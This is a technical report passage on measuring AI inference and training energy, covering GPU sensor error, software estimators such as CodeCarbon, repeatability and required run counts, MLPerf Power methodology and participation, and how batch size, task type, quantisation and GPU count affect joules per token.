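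A high correlation does not show that a sensor is well calibrated, because readings that are all 10% low correlate perfectly with the truth. On a median training run of 67 watt-hours, nvidia-smi was off by 8.3 watt-hours, or 12%, and it consistently read low. Some of that gap may come from the comparison rather than the sensor. The meter measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power drawn by everything except the GPU, including parts with no sensor. Those parts drew 783 watts when the server was idle, 811 during a light calculation and 941 in a stress test, while the GPU drew between 146 and 305. Kocher and colleagues subtracted 811 watts for them. Subtracting 783 would have raised a GPU figure of 200 watts to 228, a change of 14%. An excellent meter at the server's power supply can therefore be less useful for measuring one chip's energy than a mediocre one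 on the card.

The energy counter avoids the problem of missing samples, and *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls it exact for its purpose. The paper reports that the workstation and consumer cards it discusses lack the counter. Server cards from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, do have it, even though nvidia-smi's list of fields indicated otherwise.

It is harder to tell whether the counter is more accurate. *MelT* found that it agreed within 1.0% with sampled power multiplied by time. But both figures come from the card's own instruments, so the comparison would not reveal an error in a resistor they share. The test also repeated a single operation many times. Under such an even load, a counter that covered only a quarter of the runtime would give nearly the same total as one that covered all of it. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* warns that the counter is unreliable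 if used naively, citing Yang and colleagues, but they tested the power readings, not the counter.

Researchers still rely largely on NVML for Blackwell cards. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a server with two of them and checked the CPU's power by comparing two interfaces, but took the GPUs' energy from their counters alone. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) tried seven standard ways of reading power or energy on a small desktop machine with a Blackwell GPU. Only NVML returned anything, and only for the GPU. Yang and colleagues tested no cards newer than the H100's generation, so a 5% error for Blackwell is an extrapolation.

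### Software that estimates the rest

Tools such as CodeCarbon estimate the whole machine's energy use without a meter. CodeCarbon adds the GPU energy from NVML to the processor energy from Intel's built-in counters, and assumes memory draws 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes installed. It can then multiply the total by the data centre's PUE.

Kocher and colleagues left out the PUE and compared CodeCarbon with their meter. It was off by 10.3%, but two much larger errors had nearly cancelled. CodeCarbon assigned 750 watts to memory because the server had 2,000 gigabytes of it, while the processor's counters showed 12 watts. It also left out the fans, power-supply losses and other unmetered parts, which drew about 800 watts. With 512 gigabytes in the same server, CodeCarbon would have assigned 192 watts to memory, lowering its total by 558 watts even though real consumption would have been almost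 the same. Replacing the assumed memory power with measurements of the unmetered parts cut the maximum error to 8.9%, and to 6.6% when they estimated the load beforehand.

Other comparisons found larger errors. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) checked such tools against external measurements in hundreds of AI experiments. The estimates generally followed the pattern of real consumption but were off by up to 40%. In *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), CodeCarbon's estimates were 80% to 102% of the metered energy on three machines, and those of another tool, CarbonTracker, were 64% to 85%. The 102% figure is uncertain because that machine's meter took only one reading during the experiment. No single factor would correct CodeCarbon's figures, because its error depends on how much memory and how many fans the machine has.

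### Repeating the same run

The best recent evidence on repeatability for language models comes from Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Detail*. They tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with five models, five kinds of task and twelve combinations of settings. They ran each case, meaning one model on one task with one combination of settings, 30 times, for 9,000 runs in total. Each run began with a warm-up and 30 seconds of idle measurement, and they randomized the order so that no setting had all its runs on one day or one machine. The coefficient of variation was 0.043 for repeated measurements of the same case and 0.024 for idle measurements.

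The 4.3% variation includes differences between servers as well as variation on each one, because Zine and colleagues spread the runs over four identical servers. The models also generated text with some randomness, so the length of the answers could vary between runs. GPU power was sampled once a second. On an A100, each reading covers 25 milliseconds, so the readings covered 2.5% of the runtime. A single server producing a fixed number of tokens would probably vary by less than 4.3%. The study used no external meter, so it can't show how accurate its figures are.

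Measurements on low-power chips are much less repeatable. In *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) measured the Neural Engine, the application-specific AI circuit in Apple's phones and computers, in an M5 Pro laptop. Over 16 fresh starts with three real models, its energy per inference had coefficients of variation between 11% and 52%, compared with 1.7% to 30% for the same laptop's GPU.

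Bryngelson identifies drift in idle power as the largest source of this variance. Each run starts by measuring the laptop's idle power, which the analysis subtracts from the power under load. Idle power varied by several hundred milliwatts between runs. One small matrix multiplication on the Neural Engine drew 2.93 watts above idle, so an idle reading 0.3 watts too high makes the result 10% too low. For a large multiplication on the GPU, which drew 33 watts above idle, the same error lowers the result by only 1%.

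Background activity during a single idle measurement can make a comparison unreliable. In one set of ten runs, Bryngelson excluded one with suspiciously high idle power, and the standard deviation of the Neural Engine's efficiency fell from 456 to 88 billion operations per second per watt. The exclusion rule used only idle power, so it could not favour a preferred result. In another test, the Neural Engine's measured efficiency was 0.82 times the GPU's in a single session but 1.35 times across ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.73. Because the interval includes 1, the ten runs don't establish which is more efficient.

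Apple's tool estimates power from models, and Bryngelson had no wall meter to check the estimates. A second Apple estimate agreed with the first to within about 3% at the median, but a shared error in Apple's models would affect both.

Idle drift matters less on a data-centre GPU. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured an idle A100 at 46.8 watts. The 2.4% variation that Zine and colleagues found on their machines would change that by about one watt, less than half a percent of a 250-watt load. The definition of idle matters more. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* subtracts 76.7 watts for its A100. For a job that draws 200 watts, the first baseline leaves 153 watts and the second 123, so two careful laboratories could publish figures 20% apart from identical readings. Delestrac and colleagues found a similar spread on one A100 by changing only its clock setting.

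### Identical chips, temperature and inputs

Chips of the same model differ in performance. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) collected 18,800 hours of data from more than 90% of the GPUs in several large clusters. Within a cluster of nominally identical GPUs, performance varied by 8% on average and by 22% at most, and a few outliers took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. *PAL* (2024) attributes such differences to small variations in manufacturing, the way each chip manages its power and temperature limits, and uneven cooling. The differences persist, so a slow GPU will probably still be slow a month later.

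Both papers report differences in speed, which don't translate directly into energy. When GPUs run at the same power limit, one that takes 8% longer uses 8% more energy per inference, and an outlier that takes 1.5 times as long uses 50% more. For a job that never reaches the power limit, the difference in energy could be smaller or even go the other way.

Sensor errors add to this. If one card reads 5% high and another 5% low, the first appears to use 10.5% more energy than the second when both use the same amount. If one of two GPUs of the same model reads 10% higher, the built-in sensors alone can't show whether the chips differ or only the resistors in their sensors do.

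A hot chip leaks more current, which raises its static power, and above a set temperature it slows down to prevent damage. A run that follows another heavy job can therefore be slower or draw more power. For the most demanding comparisons, Bryngelson let the laptop cool between runs and varied which chip went first. However, software can read the M5 Pro's thermal pressure only in coarse levels, so small changes in clock speed could have gone unnoticed.

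Input values also affect energy use. According to figures from Karfakis and colleagues, an A100 uses about half as much energy for an operation on zeros as for one on real data. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion weights, all-zero inputs would cut energy per token by 13% in a batch of 64, where arithmetic is a large share of the total, but by less than 1% for a single request. Differences between ordinary prompts of the same length should be much smaller, since no real prompt consists of zeros, but a test that feeds the chip blank data could give a noticeably low figure.

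### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an engineer changes the serving software and wants to know whether the new version uses 2% less energy. With a coefficient of variation of 4.3%, a single run of each version shows almost nothing, since two runs of the same version will usually differ by more than 2%. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs needed:

**runs of each version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (coefficient of variation / difference)²**

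The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are the same, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a standard deviation of 4.3% and a difference of 2%, the formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4.3 / 2)², which rounds up to 73 runs of each version. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to 74.

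| Runs of each version | Smallest difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 74 | 2.0% |
| about 290 | 1.0% |

Alizadeh and colleagues ran each experiment three times. If their measurements were as noisy as those of Zine and colleagues, three runs would be enough to detect only large effects, and even 30 would usually miss a 2% saving. The table assumes that runs are independent and that their results follow a bell curve. Zine and colleagues found that most of theirs did not, so the table is only a rough guide to how many runs are needed.

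Reducing the noise often takes less effort than adding runs, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the coefficient of variation. If fixing the length of the answers and staying on one server halved the coefficient to 2.15%, about 19 runs of each version would be enough. It also helps to run the two versions in pairs, close together on the same machine, so that slow changes in temperature or idle power affect both alike.

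Repeating a measurement doesn't correct a calibration error. If a task uses exactly 100 joules and the sensor reads 5% high, the average of many runs settles at 105 joules. After 74 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 104 to 106, which excludes the true value, and more runs would only narrow it around 105. Alizadeh and colleagues took 3,400 samples of their GPU's idle power and concluded with 98% confidence that the true value lay within 2% of what they observed. That can hold for the sensor's average reading, but it can't hold for the true power unless the sensor is itself accurate to 2%, which more samples can't establish.

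The engineer with the new software can mostly ignore the 5% sensor error. If the sensor reads high by the same proportion every time, 100 and 98 joules become 105 and 102.9, and the saving is still 2%. The error also cancels in compute accounting when the same sensor measures both the total energy and the energy per inference. If the total comes from one GPU and the energy per inference from another, the calculated number of inferences can be wrong by about 10% in the worst case, not counting any real difference between the chips.

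Across a large group of GPUs, individual errors should partly cancel. If they were independent and spread evenly between 5% low and 5% high, the average error for 1,000 cards would be about 0.1%. Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed, and any error the cards share would not cancel. In their energy tests, both the RTX 3090 and the A100 read low.

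## What do the standard benchmarks require and report?

A laboratory can control most of these errors on its own machines, but comparing two chips usually means relying on figures from two laboratories. Benchmarks are meant to make both laboratories follow the same procedure. The strictest benchmark for energy is MLPerf Power, an optional addition to MLPerf, the AI hardware industry's standard speed tests. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, runs both MLPerf and MLPerf Power. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *MLPerf Power* and analyse 1,841 results from 60 systems, which range from sensors drawing a few milliwatts to clusters drawing hundreds of kilowatts.

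### An MLPerf Power test, step by step

An inference test involves two computers. One is the machine under test, and the other, called the Director, controls the test and logs the power.

1. The two computers synchronise their clocks over the network.
2. The Director connects to a power analyser on the machine's electricity supply. The analyser must be a model that SPEC, another benchmarking consortium, has approved.
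3. The machine runs the workload once while the analyser finds the highest current and voltage.
4. The Director fixes the analyser's ranges to suit those peaks, and the machine runs the workload again. The Director logs current, voltage and power with a time stamp on each reading.
5. If the workload finishes in under 60 seconds, the machine repeats it until 60 seconds have passed. The Director records longer workloads to the end.
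6. Software lines up the power log with the machine's own performance log and averages the readings from the period when the model was running. Start-up and data preparation don't count.
7. A committee checks the documents and judges whether the power is plausible for that machine and workload. MLCommons then publishes the accepted results with their logs.

The result for a server is a number of samples per joule, where a sample is one input, such as an image or a prompt:

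**samples per joule = samples per second / average watts**

A server that draws 4,000 watts while answering 20 prompts a second scores 0.005. Its energy per inference is the inverse, 200 joules.

The clocks have to agree because power and performance are recorded on different computers. Suppose a server draws 1,000 watts under load and 300 when idle, and the clocks are one second apart. The software then includes one second of idle power in the average. This makes the result 1.2% too low over a 60-second run and 12% too low over a six-second run, which is one reason to require a minute of data. The range-setting run is needed because part of an analyser's error is a fixed percentage of its range, so an analyser set for 20 amps measures a 2-amp load poorly.

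An analyser on the supply measures the whole machine. Tschand and colleagues insist on this because different parts are busy at different times, and a reading from the accelerator alone misses the rest. The rule can penalise small devices, because it counts Wi-Fi radios and sensors that can't be switched off, even though they do nothing for the model. Analysers are also less accurate on machines with power adapters below 75 watts, because these adapters draw current in short, sharp peaks.

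Tschand and colleagues consider separate analysers impractical for training runs on thousands of GPUs. For these runs, MLPerf accepts readings from the operator's own sensors, with documents on their accuracy, and lets the operator estimate the power of network switches it can't measure. Even the strictest public method therefore relies on the operator's own instruments at the largest sites, which are the ones a government would most want to check when accounting for compute.

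### Tiny devices

A microcontroller that listens for a wake word may draw only a few milliwatts, so the measuring equipment could easily disturb the result. MLPerf therefore puts an Arduino board between the device and the computer that controls the test. A circuit on the connection electrically isolates the device, because drawing some of its power through the data line would make it look more efficient than it is.

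The controlling computer sends the device the number of inferences to run. The device changes the voltage on one of its pins when it starts and again when it finishes, and an external monitor records these changes along with the current and voltage of the power supply. The computer adds up the energy used between the two changes and divides it by the number of inferences. For example, a device that draws 5 milliwatts for ten seconds and completes 1,000 inferences uses 50 microjoules per inference.

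That figure leaves out standby power, which can add as much to a real product's energy use as inference does. According to Tschand and colleagues, such devices are often active less than 5% of the time. At 5%, a device that draws 5 milliwatts when active averages 0.25 milliwatts over the day, and a standby draw of 0.25 milliwatts would nearly double that average.

MLPerf has no power test for phones, which fit neither of the two procedures. Connecting a phone to an external power supply changes how it normally works, and its radios and other parts draw power unpredictably.

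### Why MLPerf rejects rated power and PUE

A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is the amount of heat its cooling system must be able to remove. Most workloads stay well below this limit. Power-supply ratings are even less informative because they include margins for spikes and spare capacity. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates based on rated power with measurements and found one estimate 4.1 times too high, for a model with 2 billion weights on an H100. That GPU was drawing about a quarter of its rated power, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT assumed 70%. No single correction would fix such estimates, because the error depends on the workload.

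MLPerf rejects PUE for a different reason: PUE describes the building. If one server uses 100 joules per request in a building with Google's PUE of 1.09, and another uses 80 joules in a building with a PUE of 1.45, the totals are 109 and 116 joules, so the less efficient server appears more efficient. MLCommons would also have no practical way to verify each company's declared PUE.

MLPerf treats cooling inconsistently because it ignores energy used elsewhere in the building. It counts the fans inside an air-cooled server but not the external equipment that liquid-cooled and immersed servers depend on. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TokenPowerBench* that fans use only a few percent of a server's energy, so the advantage this gives liquid cooling is probably small, but it could reverse a close ranking. Tschand and colleagues say that measuring cooling fairly remains future work.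 They also lack a method for separate storage machines.

Dividing a site's metered energy by an MLPerf figure would therefore overestimate the number of inferences. The metered energy includes cooling, storage and data preparation, which the benchmark leaves out, as well as the energy machines use while idle.

### Benchmarks that use built-in sensors

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark measures only the GPU, using software readings. Chung and colleagues chose this boundary because GPU models vary little between servers and anyone can repeat the measurement on a rented machine. They estimate that GPUs account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's provisioned power, so the whole site's provisioned power would be 1.4 to 2 times that of its GPUs. They also describe software readings from GPUs as accurate, which is too generous given that Yang and colleagues found errors of up to about 5%.

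Its treatment of batching is the most useful part. On a real server, requests start and finish at different times, so no request has an energy reading of its own. The benchmark submits a whole set of requests at once and uses only the steady state, the period when the batch is as large as the server's settings allow. It then calculates:

**energy per response = (steady-state energy / tokens produced in that time) × average tokens per response**

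The formula excludes the start and end of the test, when the server handles fewer requests and uses more energy on each. The result therefore applies to a busy server, and a service with quiet hours would use more energy per request.

Chung and colleagues report energy per response because models differ in response length. Mistral Large's responses were 36% longer on average than those of Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the same company, and energy per token does not reflect that difference. For image and video models, which process all requests in a batch together from start to finish, they divide the batch's energy by the number of requests.

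TokenPowerBench measures more of the machine, reading the GPUs, the processor and its memory through their built-in sensors, and the whole server through its management system or its rack's power unit. It labels each reading as prefill or decode and reports joules per token and per response for models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Niu and colleagues present it as a complement to MLPerf for operators who have no specialist meter and want to know how much energy their own set-up uses.

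This convenience comes with weaker control, because Niu and colleagues set no minimum duration, sensor accuracy or number of runs. They also leave the trade-off between energy and accuracy to future work. Energy per token grew far more slowly than model size in their results, rising 7.3-fold as the number of weights rose 70-fold, but they mistakenly describe it as growing faster.

AI Energy Score, from the AI company Hugging Face, reports watt-hours and, like ML.ENERGY, counts only the GPU's energy use. It tests without batching, so its results are more relevant to someone running a private copy of a model than to a busy service.

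| | MLPerf Power (inference) | ML.ENERGY | TokenPowerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | fixed models and data, from image recognition to language | chat, coding, visual chat, images and video | text from language models |
| Boundary | whole machine | GPU | GPU, processor and memory; whole server where sensors allow |
| Instrument | external analyser | GPU's own readings | built-in sensors and rack power units |
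| Unit | samples per joule; joules per inference for tiny devices | joules per response | joules per token and per response |
| Minimum duration | 60 seconds | steady state only | none stated |
| Meter accuracy | SPEC approval | that of the GPU's sensor | none stated |
| Output quality | accuracy target for each test | not part of the energy figure | left to future work |
| Latency limit | in some tests, tighter in interactive ones | chosen by the user | none stated |
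| Runs | one to set the ranges, then measured runs | a full set of requests for each configuration | none stated |

SPEC approval covers the measuring instrument, and Tschand and colleagues don't say what percentage error it implies for the final result. A reader therefore can't assume that two MLPerf results 2% apart are really different.

ML.ENERGY instead measures many configurations first and lets the user set the latency limit, the longest acceptable wait, afterwards. The software then picks the configuration that meets the limit with the least energy. For chat, the limit might be the time between tokens, since people don't benefit from text that appears faster than they can read it. For code, it is more likely to be the time until the whole answer is ready.

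### What must be equal before ranking two chips?

To be compared, two chips must run the same model on the same inputs and produce outputs of similar length that meet the same quality target. MLPerf's Closed division enforces much of this. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), Closed entrants must use the benchmark's reference model, while Open entrants may use a different or retrained one. Only Closed results are therefore suitable for comparing chips.

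Entrants don't have to use the same number format. Tschand and colleagues found that using fewer bits per number raised energy efficiency by up to 70% while still meeting the accuracy target. A chip that can do this has a real advantage over one that can't. Without an accuracy target, though, an entrant could keep removing bits to report lower energy, even as the answers got worse.

The latency limit and the system boundary must match too, and either can reverse a ranking. Suppose a large accelerator draws 400 watts and produces 2,000 tokens a second with big batches. A tighter latency limit forces it to use small batches, and it drops to 300 watts and 500 tokens a second. A small accelerator draws 100 watts in both cases and produces 625 tokens a second under the loose limit and 400 under the tight one. Each sits in a server whose other parts draw 200 watts. These numbers are invented, but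 the effect is not exotic:

| Joules per token | Large accelerator | Small accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator only, loose limit | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Whole server, loose limit | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Whole server, tight limit | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The small accelerator uses less energy per token in the first comparison. It uses more in the second, because the server's 200 watts are spread over fewer tokens, and less in the third, because the large accelerator can no longer fill its batches. The maker of either chip could therefore publish a true figure showing that its own chip is more efficient.

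MLPerf entrants can tune their machines for speed or energy efficiency, and Tschand and colleagues found cases where giving up less than 1% of the speed improved energy efficiency by up to 28%. A ranking that compares one company's speed-tuned results with another's efficiency-tuned results could therefore be off by more than a quarter, even if everything else were equal. The compared results should also come from software of a similar age, since newer software can improve the result on the same chip.

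Comparisons across years are harder because the tests change. MLCommons (2026) reports that five of the eleven data-centre tests in the April 2026 round were new or updated. Samples per joule from two rounds are comparable only if the model, data, accuracy target and latency limit stayed the same.

Finally, the difference between the chips must exceed the measurement error, which can reach about 10% when the readings come from each chip's own built-in sensor. An external analyser reduces this error, but a single measured run of each chip is still weak evidence for a small difference.

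### How many companies measure power?

In April 2023, nearly half of the 25 organisations in MLPerf's inference round measured power, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains* (2023). In September 2025, MLCommons (2025) reported that a round with 27 organisations had only two power submissions, from Lenovo for a data-centre system and from GATEOverflow for edge devices.

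| Round | Organisations | Power testing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 25 | nearly half of the organisations |
| August 2024 | 22 | 31 results from three systems |
| September 2025 | 27 | two submissions |
| April 2026 | 24 | no count announced |
| September 2026 | 30 | no count announced |

Most of the fall came before 2025. MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations* gives the August 2024 figures. It also lists 964 performance results, so there were about 3% as many power results as performance results. The April 2025 announcement carried by TechPowerUp (2025) singled out power submissions from Fujitsu and GATEOverflow.

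The 2023 round is often summarised by its "more than 2,400" power-related measurements. Comparing that number with the two submissions of 2025 exaggerates the fall, because one submission can contain many measurements. In 2024, for example, three systems produced 31 results. The 2023 count is also hard to reconcile with other totals. MLCommons announced 50% more power results than before, yet its *MLPerf Results Show Advances in Machine Learning Inference* (2022) had already given about 2,400 for the previous round. Tschand and colleagues found only 1,841 results in a dataset covering several years. The totals probably differ because they were counted in different ways, so the share of organisations taking part is a safer guide. That share fell from nearly half to 7%.

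*Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026), written by the head of MLPerf, lists the participants in the April 2026 round but does not mention any power submissions. According to Digital Matters, the official release for the September 2026 round contains no energy figures. Neither omission shows that there were no power submissions. GATEOverflow submitted power results in both 2025 rounds and took part in April 2026, so it may have submitted them again.

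MLCommons invited more companies to submit power results in 2025 but did not explain why so few do. Niu and colleagues complain that external meters are expensive and hard to install at many sites, but that can't be the whole explanation, since nearly half the entrants measured power in 2023. Another possible reason is that MLPerf added large language models in the round after April 2023. These models often need several accelerators or servers, which makes whole-system measurement more work. Companies may also see little to gain from publishing an optional figure that could make their product look bad. No entrant has publicly confirmed either guess.

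Reviewed energy figures for new hardware are scarce. The September 2025 round included five newly available accelerators, among them Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's MI355X, but only Lenovo submitted power results for a data-centre system. Anyone who needs the energy per inference of a recent data-centre chip must usually settle for a reading from the chip's own sensor or a figure from its maker.

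## How much does a GPU's figure change with batch size, task and software?

A reading from a GPU's own sensor is of little use without knowing what the GPU was doing at the time. The widest set of relevant measurements is in *Where Do the Joules Go?* by Chung and colleagues, which covers 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. Three tasks use only text (conversation, graduate-level science problems and code completion), two add images or video to the prompt, and two generate images or video.

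Chung and colleagues ran the language models on vLLM, varying the batch size and number of GPUs. They used 16-bit numbers and tested 8-bit versions separately where these existed. As in their ML.ENERGY Benchmark, the figures include only GPU energy, and for language models they include it only while the batch is full. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that the GPUs used 55 to 59% of the energy in a server with two newer Blackwell GPUs, so a figure for the whole machine could be 1.7 to 1.8 times as high.

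### Chat and problem solving

On the B200, answers to the science problems used an average of 4,625 joules, 25 times the 184 joules for chat answers. The models reasoned at length before answering the problems but not in the chats, so outputs averaged 6,988 tokens for the problems and 717 for the chats. The longer outputs account for a factor of about ten, and higher energy per token accounts for the rest.

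Qwen 3 32B gives a cleaner comparison because it can work with or without reasoning. The same weights on a single B200 performed both tasks:

| Qwen 3 32B | Chat | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Output tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 | 11.2 |
| Joules per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 | 1.5 |
| Joules per token, largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
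| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

Length alone would raise the energy of a response from 95 joules to about 1,060. The higher energy per token then doubles it. When both tasks run in batches of 128, energy per token is still 1.5 times as high as chat's, because the chip has to read a longer stored context for every token. Running chat in batches of 512 lowers its energy per token by a further factor of 1.4.

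Problem solving stops at a batch size of 128 because of limited memory. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so its key-value cache takes up 262 kilobytes per token. Halfway through a 7,035-token answer, the cache for one request takes up 0.9 gigabytes, and 128 such requests need about 118. The model's weights fill 64 of the B200's 180 gigabytes, which leaves 116 for the cache.

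In compute accounting, one kilowatt-hour of GPU energy could represent either 38,000 chat answers or 1,600 answers to science problems from the same model on the same chip.

Reasoning doesn't always raise energy per token. *Where Does the Energy Go?* tested Qwen3.8-27B on maths problems with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning produced 21 to 75% more tokens, but energy per token changed by less than 1%, probably because the server handled one problem at a time, so longer answers couldn't reduce the batch size.

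Some of the extra length is waste. In *Towards Green AI*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) gave coding tasks to ten models with 3 to 7 billion weights, and three kept writing after they had finished the function. Cutting them off at that point saved 44 to 89% of the energy without making the code less accurate. Solovyeva and Castor ran each trial only once, but the savings are much larger than the usual variation between runs.

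Energy per token can also fall while a request uses more energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* gives an example with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on an H200 (an H100 with larger and faster memory). A batch of 16 requests, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, used 1.19 kilojoules to write 10 tokens per request and 5.93 kilojoules to write 512. Energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72 because about 1.1 kilojoules went to reading the prompts and other fixed work in both cases, and longer answers spread that over more tokens. Reporting only joules per token would show a tenfold improvement, even though the requests used five times as much energy.

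### Images and video

Chung and colleagues found that adding images to a prompt made energy per token 1.1 to 5.2 times the text-only figure, and that adding video made it 1.3 to 15 times that figure. With a model of 8 billion weights, the GPU had spare memory, but the server's CPU prepared images and video so slowly that batches stayed small and the GPU was idle much of the time. A faster GPU in the same server would be idle for even more of the time.

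Most image generators start from random noise and refine it in steps, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the size of the model. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion weights and 50 steps, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion weights and 28 steps. Generating a video clip used between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules. The upper figure, for a clip of 129 frames, is about the energy Qwen 3 32B used for 12,000 chat answers.

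### Batch size

Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five in Chung and colleagues' measurements. Energy per token falls steeply at first, then levels off as the GPU's arithmetic units fill up. For Qwen 3 Coder 30B, it levelled off at a batch of around 512. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model running on eight B200s, it was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory. However, each token takes longer to arrive when the chip is serving more requests.

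Other studies give very different factors, mostly because they start from different batch sizes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) and Ma, Afzal and colleagues' *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) both start from a single request. Niu and colleagues start from a batch of 32, after most of the saving has already occurred.

| Source | GPU | Batch sizes | Energy per token falls by a factor of |
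|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | H100 | 1 to 64 | 43 to 47 |
| Ma and colleagues | H200 | 1 to 32 | over 20 |
| Chung and colleagues | H100, B200 | varied by model | 3 to 5 |
| Niu and colleagues | H100 | 32 to 1,024 | 2 to 3 |

The 43- to 47-fold reduction is larger than the 15-fold reduction in the earlier A100 example, which assumed weights compressed to 4 bits. With 16-bit weights, the batch shares four times as much data, and the same formula gives a 35-fold reduction.

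Batching saves much less energy per token when prompts are long and answers are short. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, raising the batch size from 1 to 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when prompts had 512 tokens and answers had 10. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the factor was only 1.17, because a single long prompt already keeps the chip busy.

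### Partly loaded servers

An operator can choose the largest batch a server will accept, but the actual batch depends on how many requests arrive. *Where Does the Energy Go?* sent chat prompts to its two-GPU server at different rates and measured the power of the whole machine:

| Requests per second | Server power (watts) | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
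| 4 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

Between the first row and the last, power rose by 16% while output nearly quadrupled. But requests rose sixteenfold, so the server was probably falling behind at the highest rate. The lowest energy per token in a test like this may therefore come with delays that users would not accept.

The same server used 58.4 joules per token when it ran a single coding agent, 63 times as much as in the last row of the table. Most of that gap comes from the lack of batching, because maths problems processed one at a time used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the figure in that row. The remaining factor of two comes from the agent's growing context and from pauses while it ran tests and shell commands, when the GPUs together still drew about 150 watts.

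*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of waiting on 756 GPUs at a university over 31 days. An L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, drew around 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, and 35 watts with no program loaded. The university's long-running model servers used 48% of their GPU energy while loaded but inactive. When Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services, this share ranged from 7 to 65%.

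When idle periods account for 65% of the energy, each response uses 2.9 times as much energy as it would without them, and at 7% the factor is 1.08. The replays used one model on one type of GPU and kept the number of GPUs fixed, so an operator who releases machines at quiet times should use less energy per response than in the worst case. Chung and colleagues' figures exclude all idle energy.

### 8-bit numbers

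Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to fetch. Fetching weights dominates the energy of small batches, so in theory that is where 8-bit numbers should save most. Chung and colleagues measured the opposite when they compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
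| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | 30% more | 13 to 56% more |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | 1% more | 12% less to 32% more |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | 11% less | 29% less to no change |

The paper attributes the losses to the extra steps that 8-bit arithmetic needs, such as converting and rescaling numbers. In a small batch, these steps outweigh the savings from faster arithmetic.

For Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, however, Niu and colleagues found that 8-bit weights cut energy per token by roughly 30% under all three workloads they tried. That is closer to what the theory predicts. Software may explain the disagreement, since a program that merges the conversion steps into the main calculation spends much less energy on them. Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit version of Qwen 3 Coder 480B used more energy at every batch size, because a limitation in vLLM forced it to divide its work among the GPUs less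 evenly. The crossover points in the table may therefore move as vLLM improves.

### More GPUs

Splitting a model across more GPUs usually increases energy per token, because the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results and each has less work to do. At the same batch size, adding B200s raised energy per token in every case that Chung and colleagues tested, and adding H100s raised it in 93% of cases.

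Using more GPUs can still save energy when it allows a larger batch. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly fills the 80 gigabytes of one H100, which limits the batch to 64. Two H100s can run a batch of 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% lower than one H100's. A single B200 has room for a batch of 3,072, so a second one only adds overhead.

A model's energy per token also depends on how much memory it needs to hold all its weights, not only on how many it uses for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and it used 3.6 times less energy per token than Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its weights. Qwen 3 235B A22B also uses fewer weights per token than Qwen 3 32B, at 22 billion, but it used more energy because it needs several GPUs to hold all 235 billion.

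### Newer GPUs and AMD

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 using each GPU's lowest-energy configuration that met the same latency limit. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The median saving was 15% for generating images and 4% for video.

The range for language models was wide, from 82% less energy to 53% more. The exceptions came mostly under tight latency limits. With at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, two H100s could run Qwen 3 30B A3B in batches of 128, while one B200 managed only 64 and used more energy per token. (Chung and colleagues describe the gap once as the B200 using 53% more and once as the H100s using 53% less. The latter would mean that the B200 used 113% more.)

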